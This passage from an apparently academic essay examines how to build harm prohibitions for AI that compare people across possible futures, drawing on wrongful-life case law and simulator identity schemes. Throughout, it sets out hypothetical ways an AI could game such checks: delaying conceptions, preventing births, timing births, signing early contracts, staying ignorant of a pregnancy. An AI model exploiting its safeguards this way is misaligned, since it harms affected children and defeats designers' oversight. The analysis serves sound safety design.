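Birth order causes a smaller problem. If Ana would have had two children, the first at 80 and the second at 70, and the AI prevents the first birth, the second child becomes her first. The role rule then compares 80 with 70, a loss of 10, which is within the threshold of 10. The role "Ana's second child" is now empty, although the child who would have filled it is alive and well.

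### Which description to use

Everyone fits many descriptions, and different descriptions can match the same person with different people in another future. Suppose the AI's plan for Ana, Bea and Cleo also has Ana and Cleo swap homes before the births. The homes are equally good, so the swap doesn't change the children's welfare.

| Role | Baseline future | If the AI acts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
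| Ana's first child | 80 | 50 | −30 |
| The child born in Ana's original house | 80 | 70 (Cleo's child) | −10 |
| The child born in Cleo's original house | 40 | 50 (Ana's child) | +10 |

If M pairs children by their mothers, the prohibition blocks the act. If M pairs them by the houses where they are born, the largest loss is 10 and the prohibition permits the act. Exchanging the homes changes the verdict without a near-tie between two pairings, which the swap of hospital bookings needed under the similarity rule.

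Matching by elected office is even easier to manipulate. Suppose Dora will be the next mayor in the baseline future, with a welfare of 70, and the AI's plan would leave her at 30. If the AI also helps Frank win, and his welfare is 75, "the next mayor" gains 5 even though Dora loses 40. Any adult in the city might become mayor, so the AI can look for a winner whose welfare is high enough that the comparison shows no loss.

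Letting the AI choose the description after it has made its predictions would therefore defeat the purpose of the rule. Requiring it to pass under every description would be too strict, since some description will usually pair a fortunate person with a less fortunate one. It is better to fix a short list of roles in advance and define them by relation to people the AI already tracks. "Ana's first child" is a more stable role than one defined by a house, because Ana keeps her identifier in both futures, while a house's occupants can change. The designer must still say what makes Ana the mother. If Bea carries an embryo from Ana's egg, the child is Ana's by one definition and Bea's by another, and an AI that runs the fertility clinic can influence which women carry which embryos.

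### A mixed design

The failures of the role rule mostly involve people who are already alive, whereas the origin rule fails people who are not yet conceived. A designer can combine the two methods:

- Pair everyone who exists at the moment of choice with herself, using her identifier, and never with someone who takes her place.
- Pair everyone who comes into existence later with whoever fills the same birth role in the other future.
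- Block the act if any pair shows a loss greater than δ.

This design is close to Hare's second condition, because it uses a role only when no particular person exists in both futures. It blocks the closure of the ward, with or without the text message. It also blocks the redirected crash and, when δ is 5, the exchange of residents. The design must count an early death as a loss to the person who dies, since otherwise the AI could remove people from the comparison by killing them.

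The designer still has to decide what to do about empty roles and when a person begins to exist. An AI can exploit either of the obvious answers to the second question.

### Conception or birth

Suppose the switch from role to individual falls at conception, and Ana is newly pregnant when the AI chooses. In the baseline future her child has a welfare of 80. If the AI acts, it gives Ana a drug that ends the pregnancy, and she soon conceives another child, whose welfare will be 50. The first child exists at the moment of choice, so the design doesn't pair her with a replacement. If the designer doesn't count the end of an early pregnancy as a death, the first child is left unmatched. The second child is unmatched too, because the person who held her role in the baseline is matched as an individual. Neither method then counts the loss of 30.

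Moving the switch to birth closes this gap. Both children are then matched as Ana's first child, so the fall from 80 to 50 blocks the plan. But the AI is then allowed to end one pregnancy and bring about another whenever the second child would be about as well off as the first, unless Ana loses more than δ. People disagree deeply about whether this wrongs the first child, and the designer takes a side by choosing where to put the switch.

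A designer who prefers conception can add a check. Whenever a child conceived after the choice takes over a birth role, the AI compares her with the baseline holder of that role, even if the holder already has an identifier. This restores the loss of 30. The AI would still have to know whether Ana was pregnant, and nobody can tell in the first days after conception. If the AI found the role comparison easier to satisfy, it would have a reason to avoid learning whether she was pregnant.

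### Deciding early

The AI can also influence the moment of choice. Suppose the designer allows the role "resident" for people born after that moment, because birth roles run out over the generations. The AI signs a binding contract today to move five residents out of a town in forty years and bring in five newcomers. None of the ten has been conceived yet, so M pairs them by role. As before, the residents fall from 40 to 30 and the newcomers have 60, which the AI records as a gain of 20 for each resident.

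If the AI waited forty years to decide, the five residents would be living people with identifiers, and the AI would count a loss of 10 for each. That exceeds δ, which is 5, so the prohibition would block the move. The AI can therefore make the move permissible by deciding before its victims exist. Rechecking each step before carrying it out helps with ordinary plans but not with a contract that nobody can cancel.

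The designer could require the AI to run the later check inside its prediction. For each harmful step in a plan, the AI would imagine the world just before that step, give an identifier to everyone alive at that point, and compare taking the step with leaving it out. The AI would then count the residents' losses on the day it signs the contract. It would also count the loss to Ana's delayed child when the ward closes, even if the contract means that no real alternative would lead to her birth with the ward open. The AI has to imagine a branch in which nobody carries out the contract, which it can compute even though such a future would be strange.

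A designer must also choose whether to protect present and expected people equally. Floris argues that present people have a higher moral status than expected persons, who will gain equal status when they come to exist. If the interests at stake are equally weighty, present people take priority. A designer might imitate this by setting δ at 10 for people with identifiers and at 20 for people matched by role. Ana's child would still be protected against a loss of 30. But a loss of 15 would be permissible before the child was conceived and forbidden afterwards, so an AI could impose the loss early or postpone the conception until it had done so. Floris also leaves open whether an expected person's status rises with her probability of existing. If it does, an AI could weaken a future person's claims by making her birth less likely. Using the same threshold for everyone avoids both incentives,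 but it gives up the priority that Floris gives to present people.

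## A court's answer: Toombes v Mitchell

In *Toombes v Mitchell* (2020), Mrs Justice Lambert of the English High Court ruled that a disabled woman could sue over a mistake even though the woman would never have been conceived without it. The judge rejected the argument of the defendant's barrister, which was in effect the non-identity argument.

### The appointment

On 27 February 2001, Caroline Toombes saw her family doctor, Philip Mitchell, about trying for a baby. Doctors routinely advised women in her position that folic acid, taken before conception and in early pregnancy, may reduce the risk of neural tube defects, in which the spine or brain doesn't form properly. Mitchell didn't tell her this. She conceived soon afterwards, and her daughter Evie was born that November with a defect that tethers the spinal cord, severely limits her mobility and causes incontinence.

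The case came to court twice. In 2020 Lambert decided only the legal question, using facts both sides had agreed for that purpose. With proper advice, Mrs Toombes would have waited some weeks for the folic acid to build up. Evie was conceived during those weeks, so she would never have existed. Her mother would instead have had "a genetically different person" without the defect.

In 2021 Judge Coe had to decide whether these facts were true. QMLR's *Toombes v Mitchell* (2022), a report by barristers, explains that Evie first had to show she hadn't already been conceived by the time of the appointment. This was possible because her mother's last period had started two weeks before it. The judge believed Mrs Toombes's evidence that she had not had sex in those two weeks, and that she would have waited to conceive if Mitchell had advised her properly. According to NHS Resolution's *Case of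 Note*, Mitchell couldn't remember the details of the appointment and had only a brief note, which he admitted was inadequate. The court therefore relied largely on the parents' memories of events twenty years earlier to decide who would have been born.

### The wording of the Act

Evie sued under the *Congenital Disabilities (Civil Liability) Act 1976*, which Parliament passed after the drug thalidomide had disabled many children before birth. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, had drafted it. Section 1(2) covers two kinds of occurrence before or during birth:

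- **Paragraph (a):** one that affected either parent "in his or her ability to have a normal, healthy child".
- **Paragraph (b):** one that affected the mother during pregnancy, or her or the child during birth, so that the child has disabilities "which would not otherwise have been present".

Paragraph (b) requires a particular child to show that she would otherwise have been born healthy, which, in the terms used for the AI, matches the child with herself. Paragraph (a) concerns the parents' ability to have *a* healthy child, whichever child that might be, and so implies a role rule. The Act therefore resembles the mixed design that pairs existing people by identifier and later ones by birth role, with the switch at conception.

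Parliament later added section 1A for fertility treatment. It covers a disability caused by something a clinic did or failed to do when selecting, storing or handling an embryo, or the eggs and sperm used to create it. If a clinic damages a stored embryo, the same embryo could have become a healthy child, so there is a loss under an origin rule. If the clinic carelessly selects an embryo with a serious disorder, the alternative was usually to implant another embryo, and the child who is born would not have existed, so there is no loss under an origin rule. Section 1A makes the clinic liable in both cases if it also breached a legal duty to a parent, so the section can't be based on an origin rule alone.

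### What happened to the other child

Mitchell's barrister, Christopher Johnston, argued that nothing had happened to Mrs Toombes that could count as an "occurrence", because her body was in the same state after the appointment as before. Lambert answered that the occurrence was sexual intercourse while Mrs Toombes was short of folic acid.

His larger argument was that Evie could only have existed with her disability. Her real complaint must therefore be that she exists, and a court would have to compare her life with non-existence. He said the healthy sibling who would have been born instead was irrelevant, because that child would have been a different person.

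Lambert accepted that Evie never had a chance of being born without the disability, but held that this didn't bar the claim. She relied on the Law Commission's report of 1974, which discussed children disabled by syphilis that their fathers had passed on at conception. The wrong also caused the conception, so without it the children would never have existed. The Commission still thought the children should have a remedy, because they were seeking compensation for the disability and not for being born. Lambert noted that paragraph (b) contains the words "which would not otherwise have been present" and that these words had been deliberately left out of paragraph (a). Someone who sues under paragraph (a) need not prove that she would still have been born without the wrong.

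The Commission recommended assessing damages by comparing the child with the same child "had he not suffered from the disability". Evie claimed the extra costs of her disability, not all her living expenses. The comparison doesn't use non-existence or the welfare of her younger sibling, who was born healthy.

The sibling who would have been born matters only to causation. Lambert said that a claim fails if the mother could not have had a healthy child whatever the circumstances of the intercourse. She imagined a doctor who wrongly reassures a couple about their genes, and the couple then has a child with an inherited disability. That child would have no claim, even though the couple would not have conceived her if the doctor had advised them correctly.

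This example is less clear-cut than Lambert suggests. If each parent carries one copy of a faulty recessive gene, each child has a three in four chance of escaping the disorder, so another conception an hour later would probably have produced a healthy child. The example works better as a point about risk. Waiting would have lowered the risk for Mrs Toombes's next child because the folic acid would have had time to build up, but the carriers' risk stays at one in four however long they wait. An AI that can't predict which sperm will succeed could still apply a role rule that compares risks in this way.

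Mrs Toombes could also have sued in her own right for the costs of the disability, but only for those expected to fall within her own lifetime. An AI that protected future children only by counting their mothers' losses would similarly leave out any needs a child may have after her mother dies.

### When the alternative was no birth

English law treats a child differently if better advice would have led her mother to end the pregnancy. In *McKay v Essex Area Health Authority* (1982), as Lambert describes it, a child was born disabled because her mother had caught rubella while pregnant. The child argued that her mother would have had an abortion if competent doctors had warned her. The Court of Appeal rejected this "wrongful life" claim. It refused to impose on doctors a duty to the child to end her life, and it could not calculate damages by comparing a disabled life with non-existence.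 Parliament had already excluded such claims for later births through the wording of paragraph (b).

The High Court of Australia considered very similar facts in *Harriton v Stephens* (2006). A doctor wrongly assured Olga Harriton that her illness was not rubella, and her daughter Alexia was born blind and deaf, with other severe disabilities. Justice Crennan, whose reasons Chief Justice Gleeson and Justice Gummow adopted, held that a claimant must show that the negligence left her worse off. Here that would mean comparing Alexia's life with non-existence, which Crennan called impossible because no evidence could establish what non-existence is like. Stretton (2006) argues in *Harriton v Stephens; Waller v James* that this conclusion was unjustified.

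Crennan also rejected a comparison with a "notional life without disabilities", which a claimant in a related case had proposed. She called this a legal fiction, since Alexia could never have had such a life, and said it would make the doctor liable for disabilities he didn't cause. But Evie could never have had a life without disability either, and the Law Commission had recommended almost the same comparison for claims like hers, so the fiction can't explain why Evie won and Alexia lost. The better explanation is that the virus disabled Alexia and the doctor's mistake only allowed her birth, whereas Mitchell's mistake led to Evie being conceived in conditions that caused her disability.

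The Law Commission made the same distinction when it wrote that no adviser in a case like Alexia's could have brought about the birth of a normal child. This is true of that pregnancy, but a woman who ends an affected pregnancy may conceive again, and her next child may well be healthy. If the law still matched children by role after conception, a court could compare Alexia with that later child, much as paragraph (a) allows for Evie. The law stops matching by role at conception partly because going further would treat an existing pregnancy as replaceable.

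### Partial damages in California

In *Turpin v. Sortini*, doctors failed to notice that a couple's first daughter, Hope, had hereditary deafness. According to LexPlug's summary of the case for law students, her parents relied on the doctors' diagnosis when they conceived a second daughter, Joy. The Supreme Court of California allowed Joy to recover the extraordinary expenses of treating the inherited condition (Kaus, 1982). She could not recover general damages, such as compensation for pain and suffering, for being born impaired instead of not being born at all.

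Joy's claim closely resembles Lambert's example of a couple with a genetic disorder, in which an English child would get nothing. The Californian court reasoned that it would be anomalous if parents could recover the costs of care but the child who needs it could not. The High Court of Australia observed that American courts that award such costs have sometimes openly set aside the comparison with non-existence for reasons of social or economic policy. A court can add up the price of hearing aids and special teaching without deciding whether Joy is worse off than she would otherwise have been. Few courts have taken this approach. By 1990, according to Justia's *Walker by Pizano v. Mart*, at least twenty American states had considered wrongful life claims, and the highest courts of only three had allowed them, all with limited damages.

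### A transfusion nine years earlier

*Renslow v. Mennonite Hospital* (1977) looks simpler because the claim didn't depend on a delayed conception. In 1965 an Illinois hospital twice gave a thirteen-year-old, Emma, blood of the wrong Rh type. According to PastPaperHero's *Renslow v. Mennonite Hosp*, she had no immediate reaction and learned that her blood had become sensitised only in December 1973, from a prenatal blood test. Her daughter Leah was born prematurely in March 1974, with jaundice, and needed transfusions to replace her blood. According to LexPlug's *Renslow v. Mennonite Hospital*, the court ruled that a hospital can owe a duty to someone not yet conceived if that person's injury is a reasonably foreseeable result of the hospital's negligence.

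If the hospital had used the right blood in 1965, Emma's stay would have been at least slightly different, and the effects would have had about eight years to spread before she conceived. If a few milliseconds can change which sperm succeeds, as MacAskill and Mogensen suppose, her healthy child would almost certainly have been somebody other than Leah. Leah was then in the same position as Evie. This doesn't affect foreseeability, because a hospital can foresee that a girl's future child may suffer without foreseeing which child she will have.

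### Why some claims succeed

The origin rule gives nearly the same answer in all these cases, whatever the courts decided. The table assumes that every child has a life worth living and that the rule ignores people who exist in only one future.

| Case | Without the mistake | Loss under the origin rule | Loss under the role rule | Child's claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Toombes* | A healthy child, conceived later | None | Yes | Allowed |
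| *Renslow* | A healthy child | Almost certainly none | Yes | Allowed |
| *Turpin* | No conception at that time | None | Only if a healthy child follows | Extra costs only |
| *McKay* and *Harriton* | An abortion | None | Only if a healthy child follows | Refused |

The role rule fits the decisions better. Evie and Leah each took the place of a child who would probably have been healthy. In the other cases, there might have been no other child, and the courts either rejected the claim or awarded costs they could calculate without assuming one.

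The wording of a statute can still override this pattern. Johnston cited a 2017 case about a boy whose disabilities resulted from his grandfather's rape of his mother. The Court of Appeal denied him compensation under a scheme for victims of crime because he had not been conceived when the crime took place. Lambert distinguished the case because it concerned a different scheme.

*Toombes* is also a decision by a single judge. Pulse's *GP who lost folic acid legal case will not appeal verdict* reported that Mitchell would not challenge it, and Medical Protection, an organisation that supports doctors facing legal claims, noted that appeal courts had yet to consider the point. *Fifty years of the Congenital Disabilities (Civil Liability) Act 1976* (Purshouse and Cave, 2026) describes a stream of criticism of the Act that began before it became law.

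### What an AI designer can borrow

The most useful idea is the measure of loss. Because a role rule compares two different children, it mixes the effects of an injury with genetic luck. Suppose the AI's act delays Ana's conception and also injures the child. The baseline child would have a welfare of 80. The delayed child has luckier genes and would have a welfare of 100, but the injury lowers it to 70. Under the role rule, the loss is 10, which is within the threshold, so the act is permitted. Under the Law Commission's comparison, the loss is 30.

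It also avoids a role rule's mistake of counting a harm when a harmless delay only changes a child's genes, since that child has no injury.

To use this measure, the AI would need a third prediction, in which the same child is conceived but not injured. For Evie, the world model would have to simulate the same conception in a mother who already had enough folic acid, although she could only have reached that level by waiting.

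But the measure has a narrow scope. Under the Act, a disability is a "deformity, disease or abnormality", or a predisposition to a physical or mental defect. A child whose mother is too young to give him a good start in life is disadvantaged, but not necessarily disabled. A designer who wants the AI to protect children from poverty or neglect would have to define an uninjured life.

*Toombes* also gives a reason to reconsider the baseline. If F₀ is the future in which the AI does nothing, a medical AI that never mentioned folic acid to Mrs Toombes could not break the prohibition, because its silence would be the baseline. The court instead compared Mitchell's conduct with what a competent doctor would have done. A designer could likewise use competent advice as the default act. This works only for an AI with a defined duty, just as the Act makes a defendant liable to the child only if he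 breached a legal duty to a parent.

### Single cases and repeated choices

A court judges one past act, usually by someone who wasn't looking for a way around the test. Mitchell's advice changed who was born, but he gained nothing from that change. An AI that plans thousands of acts, each judged by the same test, could search for cases the test misses.

The standard of proof is one of them. Judge Coe decided the facts on the balance of probabilities, meaning whether they were more likely than not. Suppose an AI's act raises the rate of a birth defect from two in a thousand to three in a thousand, across a million births. About three thousand children are then affected, a thousand more than otherwise. There is only a one-in-three chance that the AI caused any given child's disability, so on this standard alone none could prove her claim. A prohibition that applied only if the AI had probably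 harmed a particular child would permit the act. The AI should instead add up the expected injuries before it acts.

Damages also differ from a person-indexed prohibition, which is supposed to rule an act out. A company that must pay damages for an injury can still decide that the act is worth the money.

Section 1(4) leaves another gap. When the occurrence came before conception, a defendant is normally not liable if either parent knew, at the time of conception, of the particular risk it created. This exception is reasonable for parents who knowingly accept a risk, but an AI that copied it could pollute a city's water and send every household an accurate warning about birth defects. The prohibition would not protect the children of couples who conceived after reading the warning. The designer could have the AI count injuries regardless of what the parents knew, but it would then also have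 to count an injury when it gave a couple sound advice and they chose to take the risk.

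## Disease simulators that match newborns across runs

To estimate what a health programme would achieve, epidemiologists often simulate a population twice, once with the programme and once without. Each run may contain thousands of births. The software needs a rule for deciding which newborns in the two runs are the same person, because that rule determines which random draws each child gets. The rules in use are exact enough for an AI designer to copy.

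### One list of random numbers

These simulators follow each person separately and use random numbers to decide what happens to her, such as whether she catches an infection or has a child this year. If the two runs use unrelated numbers, many people will fare differently for reasons that have nothing to do with the programme. Modellers therefore try to use *common random numbers*, giving the same event the same number in both runs. Vivarium's *Random Number Generation*, part of the documentation for one such simulator, gives an example. If a truck hits someone in the baseline run, the same truck must hit her at the same moment in the other run, unless the programme concerns traffic accidents.

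A computer usually takes its random numbers from a single list. A starting value called the seed determines the list, and each request takes the next number. Modellers commonly start two runs from the same seed, but this works only while they make the same requests in the same order. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026) show in *Realizing Common Random Numbers* how it fails in a model of two people on a single day.

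The program tests whether person 1 catches an infection and, if she does, draws her incubation time. It then does the same for person 2. Neither can infect the other that day. Suppose that each has an infection risk of 0.5, that vaccinating person 1 lowers her risk to 0.1, and that a person is infected if the number drawn for them is below their risk.

| Next number on the list | Nobody vaccinated | Person 1 vaccinated |
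|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Person 1 falls ill | Person 1 stays well |
| 0.2 | Person 1's incubation time | Person 2 falls ill |
| 0.8 | Person 2 stays well | Not yet used |

The vaccine did nothing to person 2, yet she stays well in one run and falls ill in the other because she gets the third number if person 1 falls ill and the second if person 1 does not. An AI that applied a person-indexed prohibition to these two runs would refuse to vaccinate person 1 because of the harm to person 2.

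With these risks, the false harm appears in a tenth of all paired runs, and a false benefit appears in another tenth. These errors cancel out in the average, and Buffalo and colleagues accept that each run is a good simulation on its own. But errors that an epidemiologist could average away would still trigger a prohibition applied to each person separately.

Buffalo and colleagues also describe a test for the fault, in which the modeller adds a placebo that uses up extra random numbers but changes nothing else, then checks whether anyone's fate changes. Passing the test doesn't prove the program is sound. Because a placebo leaves every birth as it was, the test also cannot show whether a rule for matching newborns works when an act changes who is born.

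### Starsim's streams and slots

Starsim, a simulator from the Institute for Disease Modeling, keeps the numbers aligned by other means, which Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, describe:

1. Each kind of decision, such as whether someone gets a vaccine, has its own stream of random numbers.
2. At every time step, each stream jumps to a position that depends only on the number of the step, so extra requests in one step don't affect the next.
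3. Each simulated person has a *slot*, which says which number in that step's row belongs to her.
4. For an event between two people, such as transmission, Starsim mixes the numbers of both.

Klein and colleagues give an example with five people and whole numbers. A person gets the vaccine if her vaccination number is below 5. She falls ill if her infection number is below 5, but vaccination lowers that threshold to 4.

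| Person | Infection number | Vaccination number | Without the programme | With the programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2 | Well | Well, vaccinated |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | Ill | Ill |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | Well | Well, vaccinated |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | Ill | Well, vaccinated |
| 5 | 2 | 7 | Ill | Ill |

The vaccine changes only person 4's health. With a single list, the vaccination decisions would use up the first five numbers, so person 1, who is unvaccinated, would fall ill only in the run with the programme.

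Everyone present at the start has the same slot in both runs. Starsim assigns a newborn's slot using her mother's. It generates a new row of random slot numbers at each time step, and the entry at the mother's slot becomes the child's slot. Suppose the mother's slot is 3 and the third entry at step 12 is 871. If she has a child at step 12 in both runs, the child gets slot 871 and the same random draws in both, however many other women have already given birth.

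Two people can get the same slot by chance. Klein and colleagues call them twins, because they get the same number whenever they face the same decision at the same step. If slots were drawn evenly from 100,000 possibilities, a group of 1,000 newborns would contain about five such pairs on average. These pairs matter little in a study of averages, but a matching rule M has to match each twin in one run to one of the twins in the other, and the slot alone isn't enough to do that. According to the Institute for Disease Modeling's *What's new*, a record of changes to the software, Starsim has also stored the identifier of each child's parent since 2024. A designer could use that to tell most twins apart.

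### What the savings in runs measure

Let X be the number of deaths in a run without the programme and Y the number in the paired run with it. After N pairs of runs, the standard error of the estimated difference is

SE = √[(Var X + Var Y − 2 Cov(X, Y)) / N]

Common random numbers increase the covariance, and so lower the standard error, because they pair a run that has many unlucky people with another run in which the same people are unlucky. Since the standard error falls only with the square root of N, halving it this way reduces the number of runs needed for a given precision by three-quarters.

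Klein and colleagues tested the method on a package of care for mothers who bleed heavily after giving birth. They did 250 runs, each with 100,000 simulated people. They assumed that the package prevents about 60% of deaths from such bleeding, and that infants who lose their mothers are more likely to die. When the package reached 10% of births, Starsim's method reduced the standard error 6.2-fold compared with a single list, so a modeller would need about 1/38 as many runs for the same precision. At 90% of births, the standard error fell only 1.75-fold, and a modeller would need about a third as many runs, because the wider programme changes more lives and the two runs have less in common.

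Their second study asked what would happen if a campaign of male circumcision against HIV continued or stopped. Each run had 10,000 simulated people. Here the infection could spread from person to person, and the savings shrank as the simulated period grew longer:

| Simulated period | Saving in runs for deaths averted | Saving in runs for infections averted |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 95-fold | 24-fold |
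| 20 years | 5.7-fold | 2.3-fold |
| 50 years | 1.6-fold | 1.4-fold |

These figures measure how precisely the simulator estimates the difference between two totals, but they don't show that it matched newborns correctly. After both runs finish, swapping the identifiers of any two newborns in one run's records would leave the totals unchanged, and so also the covariance and standard error. But if one newborn had a welfare of 80 and the other had 40, the swap could make the records show a loss of 40 for a child who had lost nothing.

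The largest saving, 95-fold after five years, must come mainly from people who were present at the start, who are easy to match. Nobody born during the run is older than five by then, so the campaign has had almost no chance to protect them from sexual transmission. Two runs can diverge even when every identifier is correct, because preventing one infection changes who can infect whom later on. The fall to 1.6-fold over fifty years therefore doesn't mean that the matching becomes less accurate.

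### Naming the event

The 2026 paper, which Klein also co-wrote, dispenses with lists and streams. The program computes each random number from the seed and a key that names the event:

U = g(seed, event key)

For person 2's infection on day 0, the key might be "infection, person 2, day 0". The function g always returns the same number for the same seed and key, so person 2's number is the same whether or not person 1 fell ill and needed an incubation time. Buffalo and colleagues call this property *execution invariance*. Each random number then behaves like a background variable in a structural causal model and stays fixed when the modeller changes an act.

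Using the same random number for a patient in both runs builds in an assumption about who gains and who loses. Suppose that a patient recovers without treatment if the number, U, is below 0.5 and recovers on a drug if U is below 0.8. Anyone who would recover untreated also recovers on the drug, so the drug harms nobody. Yet the second treatment in the example of Richens and colleagues has exactly these recovery rates, and one patient in ten dies on it but would have lived untreated. To capture that harm, the modeller needs a separate number for whether the patient is allergic. For a single event of this kind, sharing one number always gives the lowest harm that the two risks allow. An AI's designers should therefore be wary of sharing one number by default, even though it is an excellent way to save computing time.

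It can also be unclear which event in one run is the same as which event in the other. Buffalo and colleagues imagine a patient with an appointment at a clinic. In the baseline run she sees one health worker, j, and in the other run she sees another, k, because j is absent. Everything in the model that affects the patient's risk is the same. There are two reasonable ways to write the key:

- **By appointment:** the key names the patient, the time and the number of the appointment. The patient has the same luck whichever worker she sees.
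- **By pair:** the key names the patient, the time and the worker. Seeing k instead of j gives the patient a fresh random number.

If the risk is 0.3 either way, keying by appointment means that changing the worker never changes whether the patient falls ill. Keying by pair means that she falls ill with k but not with j in 21% of cases (0.7 × 0.3), and with j but not with k in another 21%. In this second scheme, Buffalo and colleagues hold that no valid comparison exists for the individual patient once the worker changes, and that only averages are meaningful. An AI that made the comparison anyway would find that a routine change of rota harms about a fifth of patients. (Starsim mixes the numbers of both people in a transmission, so it in effect uses the pair.)

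Keying by appointment assumes that workers differ only in ways the model includes. If worker k is careless about washing her hands and the model leaves this out, the assumption is wrong.

Buffalo and colleagues conclude that the choice of key cannot be automated, and they compare it to the dispute over identity across possible worlds and Lewis's theory of counterparts. Either key gives the same risk of infection in each future, so neither simulated nor real data can show which is right, and somebody has to decide what the comparison should hold fixed. A program can still apply a default. A single list of random numbers does so without anyone noticing, since it treats two events as the same until an extra request shifts the numbers.

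### Identifiers for newborns

The key for an event usually contains a person's identifier, so that identifier has to be stable too. Many simulators number people in order of arrival. This has the same fault as the single list, because one extra birth changes the number of everyone born afterwards.

Buffalo and colleagues propose to build a child's identifier from her parent's identifier and her place in the birth order:

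child's identifier = h(parent's identifier, k)

Here k is 1 for the parent's first child, 2 for the second, and so on, and h is a function that turns the parent's identifier and k into a new identifier. If Ana is person 7, her first child is h(7, 1), and that child's second child is h(h(7, 1), 2). Births in other families do not affect these identifiers. If a vaccine saves a woman who then has children, those children are unmatched because nobody has their identifiers in the run where she died.

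This formula is a role rule, because whoever is Ana's first child gets the identifier. Buffalo and colleagues acknowledge that other models may work better if the key includes the time of birth.

Vivarium uses another method, which looks for a person with the same characteristics in each run. The modeller chooses these in advance, for example time of entry, age and sex. Vivarium's *Common Random Numbers* uses the example of John Smith, the 500th person in a simulation that starts with 300 people, who is born after two years. In a second run, the intervention doubles fertility, so the 500th person arrives after only one year and is somebody else. Matching by order of entry would therefore fail, but the chosen characteristics must identify only one person, and two girls born in the same time step share all three. Unless the modeller also includes the mother, John's match could be a boy born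 to another family on the same day.

### A prevented birth and a delayed birth

Suppose Ana has a child in year 1 and another in year 4 in the baseline future. An act prevents the first birth but leaves the second unchanged. Starsim finds the younger child's slot from Ana's slot and the time step, neither of which has changed, so it matches the child to herself in the baseline. Under the birth-order scheme, the child born in year 4 is now Ana's first, so she gets the identifier her older sibling had in the baseline, and her own baseline identifier, h(7, 2), goes unused.

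In a simulator, this makes the comparison strange and can also change what happens to the child. The identifier is part of the key for every later event in her life, so she gets the random draws her sibling would have had. She may catch measles in one run and not in the other, although the act did nothing to her except remove an older sibling.

Now suppose Ana has only one child and the act delays the birth by one time step. The child is Ana's first either way, so the birth-order scheme keeps the match. But Starsim reads a different row of slot numbers and will almost certainly give the child a different slot.

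| Change | Starsim's slots | Parent and birth order | Vivarium's time, age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| First birth prevented, second as before | Second child keeps her match | Second child gets the first child's identifier | Second child keeps her match |
| Only birth delayed by one step | Match lost | Match kept | Match lost |

The delay needed to break a match in Starsim depends on the length of a step, which may be a day, a week, a month or a year. The Institute for Disease Modeling's *Pregnancy*, part of Starsim's documentation, describes adding properties for the "just-conceived", so the relevant date is probably that of conception. With monthly steps, an hour's delay moves a conception into the next month in only about 1 in 730 cases. Otherwise, Ana's child keeps her slot, although a different sperm has almost certainly fertilised the egg. Starsim therefore usually matches the two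 children after a short delay, as a role rule would, but fails to match them if the delay crosses into a new month, as an origin rule would.

A lost or mistaken match also affects later generations. If Ana's child has the wrong slot or identifier, so do that child's children, because their identifiers are derived from their parent's. Under the birth-order scheme, preventing one first birth can therefore match two whole lines of descendants with people nobody would regard as their counterparts.

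### Identifiers that the act can change

Buffalo and colleagues say that a key shouldn't contain anything the intervention changes, which explains both failures. In their example, a modeller includes the day's total number of infections in the key for each person's infection. Any programme that prevents one case would then change everybody's random draw. If the number of infections affects a person's risk, it belongs in the calculation of that risk, not in the key. Vivarium's documentation similarly recommends building keys from characteristics that will be the same in both simulations.

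Whether a scheme meets the principle depends on the intervention. Starsim's slots depend on the mother and the time step, so they stay the same under a programme that doesn't change the timing of births. Parent-and-birth-order identifiers depend on the mother and how many children she has already had, so they are safe for a programme that delays births but doesn't prevent or add any. Contraception changes both the timing and the number of births, so neither scheme is safe for it.

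An AI that influences births can get around the prohibition under either scheme. Suppose Ana's first child, born in year 1, has a welfare of 40 in the baseline future, and her second child, born in year 4, has 80. The AI's objective favors closing the newborn ward in year 4, which would lower the second child's welfare to 45. M pairs people with the same identifier, the threshold δ is 10, and the prohibition ignores unmatched people. If the AI only closes the ward, the loss is 35 under both schemes, so the prohibition blocks the closure.

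Under Starsim's scheme, the AI can delay the second conception by one time step. The child then gets a new slot and has no match, so no loss appears. This resembles the text message that evades the origin rule, except that the AI can look up the date on which the next step begins instead of guessing whether the disturbance will reach the sperm.

The delay doesn't work under the birth-order scheme, because the child is still Ana's second, but the AI can prevent the first birth instead. The child born in year 4 then becomes Ana's first. Under the prohibition, her 45 is compared with her sibling's 40, which gives a recorded gain of 5.

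A cautious designer might run both checks and block the closure if either shows a loss of more than 10. If the AI only prevented the first birth, the closure would still be blocked, because Starsim's scheme would still compare 80 with 45. It would also be blocked if the AI only delayed the second conception. But if the AI did both, the closure would pass both checks, because the child would have no match by slot and would be 5 better off when matched by birth order.

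Pairing each mother's children by the nearest date of birth would handle both the prevented birth and the short delay correctly, but it would also let the AI change the verdict by timing a birth. If the AI can arrange for Ana to have only one child, with a welfare of 45, a birth in year 2.4 would match that child to the sibling born in year 1, whose welfare is 40, and the closure would pass. A birth in year 2.6 would match her to the sibling born in year 4, whose welfare is 80, and the prohibition would block the closure.

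An agent that controls births can change any fact about a birth, including the date, the order and, through embryo selection, the sex. If it runs a fertility clinic, it may also change which woman carries the child. Only facts from before the choice are beyond its control, and these can identify Ana but not one particular future child of hers. Read strictly, the principle therefore rules out every identifier that could match a child conceived after the choice.

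For harms that come after conception, the AI can still satisfy the principle by running a check before each harmful step, the same check that catches contracts signed decades in advance. In a simulator, the AI can do this by copying the entire state just before the ward closes, then continuing one copy with the ward open and the other with it closed. Ana's child is in both copies, so no formula is needed to match newborns between them.

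Copying the state doesn't help when the harm occurs at conception. In Evie Toombes's case, the mistake affected both when her mother conceived and under what conditions. A copy made before conception contains no Evie to compare, and in a copy made afterwards the damage has probably already begun.

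## Probabilistic and learned world models

A newborn in a disease simulator has an identifier because a programmer wrote a formula that assigns one. A more general AI system may have to predict a population whose size and members nobody knows in advance. It may also rely on a neural network that learned from video or text and contains no formula for persons. Before M can pair people across futures, the designer has to find out what in the model represents a person.

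### Children named by their parents

*BLOG* (Milch, Marthi and colleagues, 2005) introduced Bayesian Logic, or BLOG, a language for probability models of worlds with unknown objects. *Probabilistic Programming Concepts* (2013) lists two common assumptions that a BLOG model can drop: that the modeller knows all the objects in advance, and that different names refer to different objects. On a radar screen, for example, the number of aircraft is unknown, and two blips may come from the same one.

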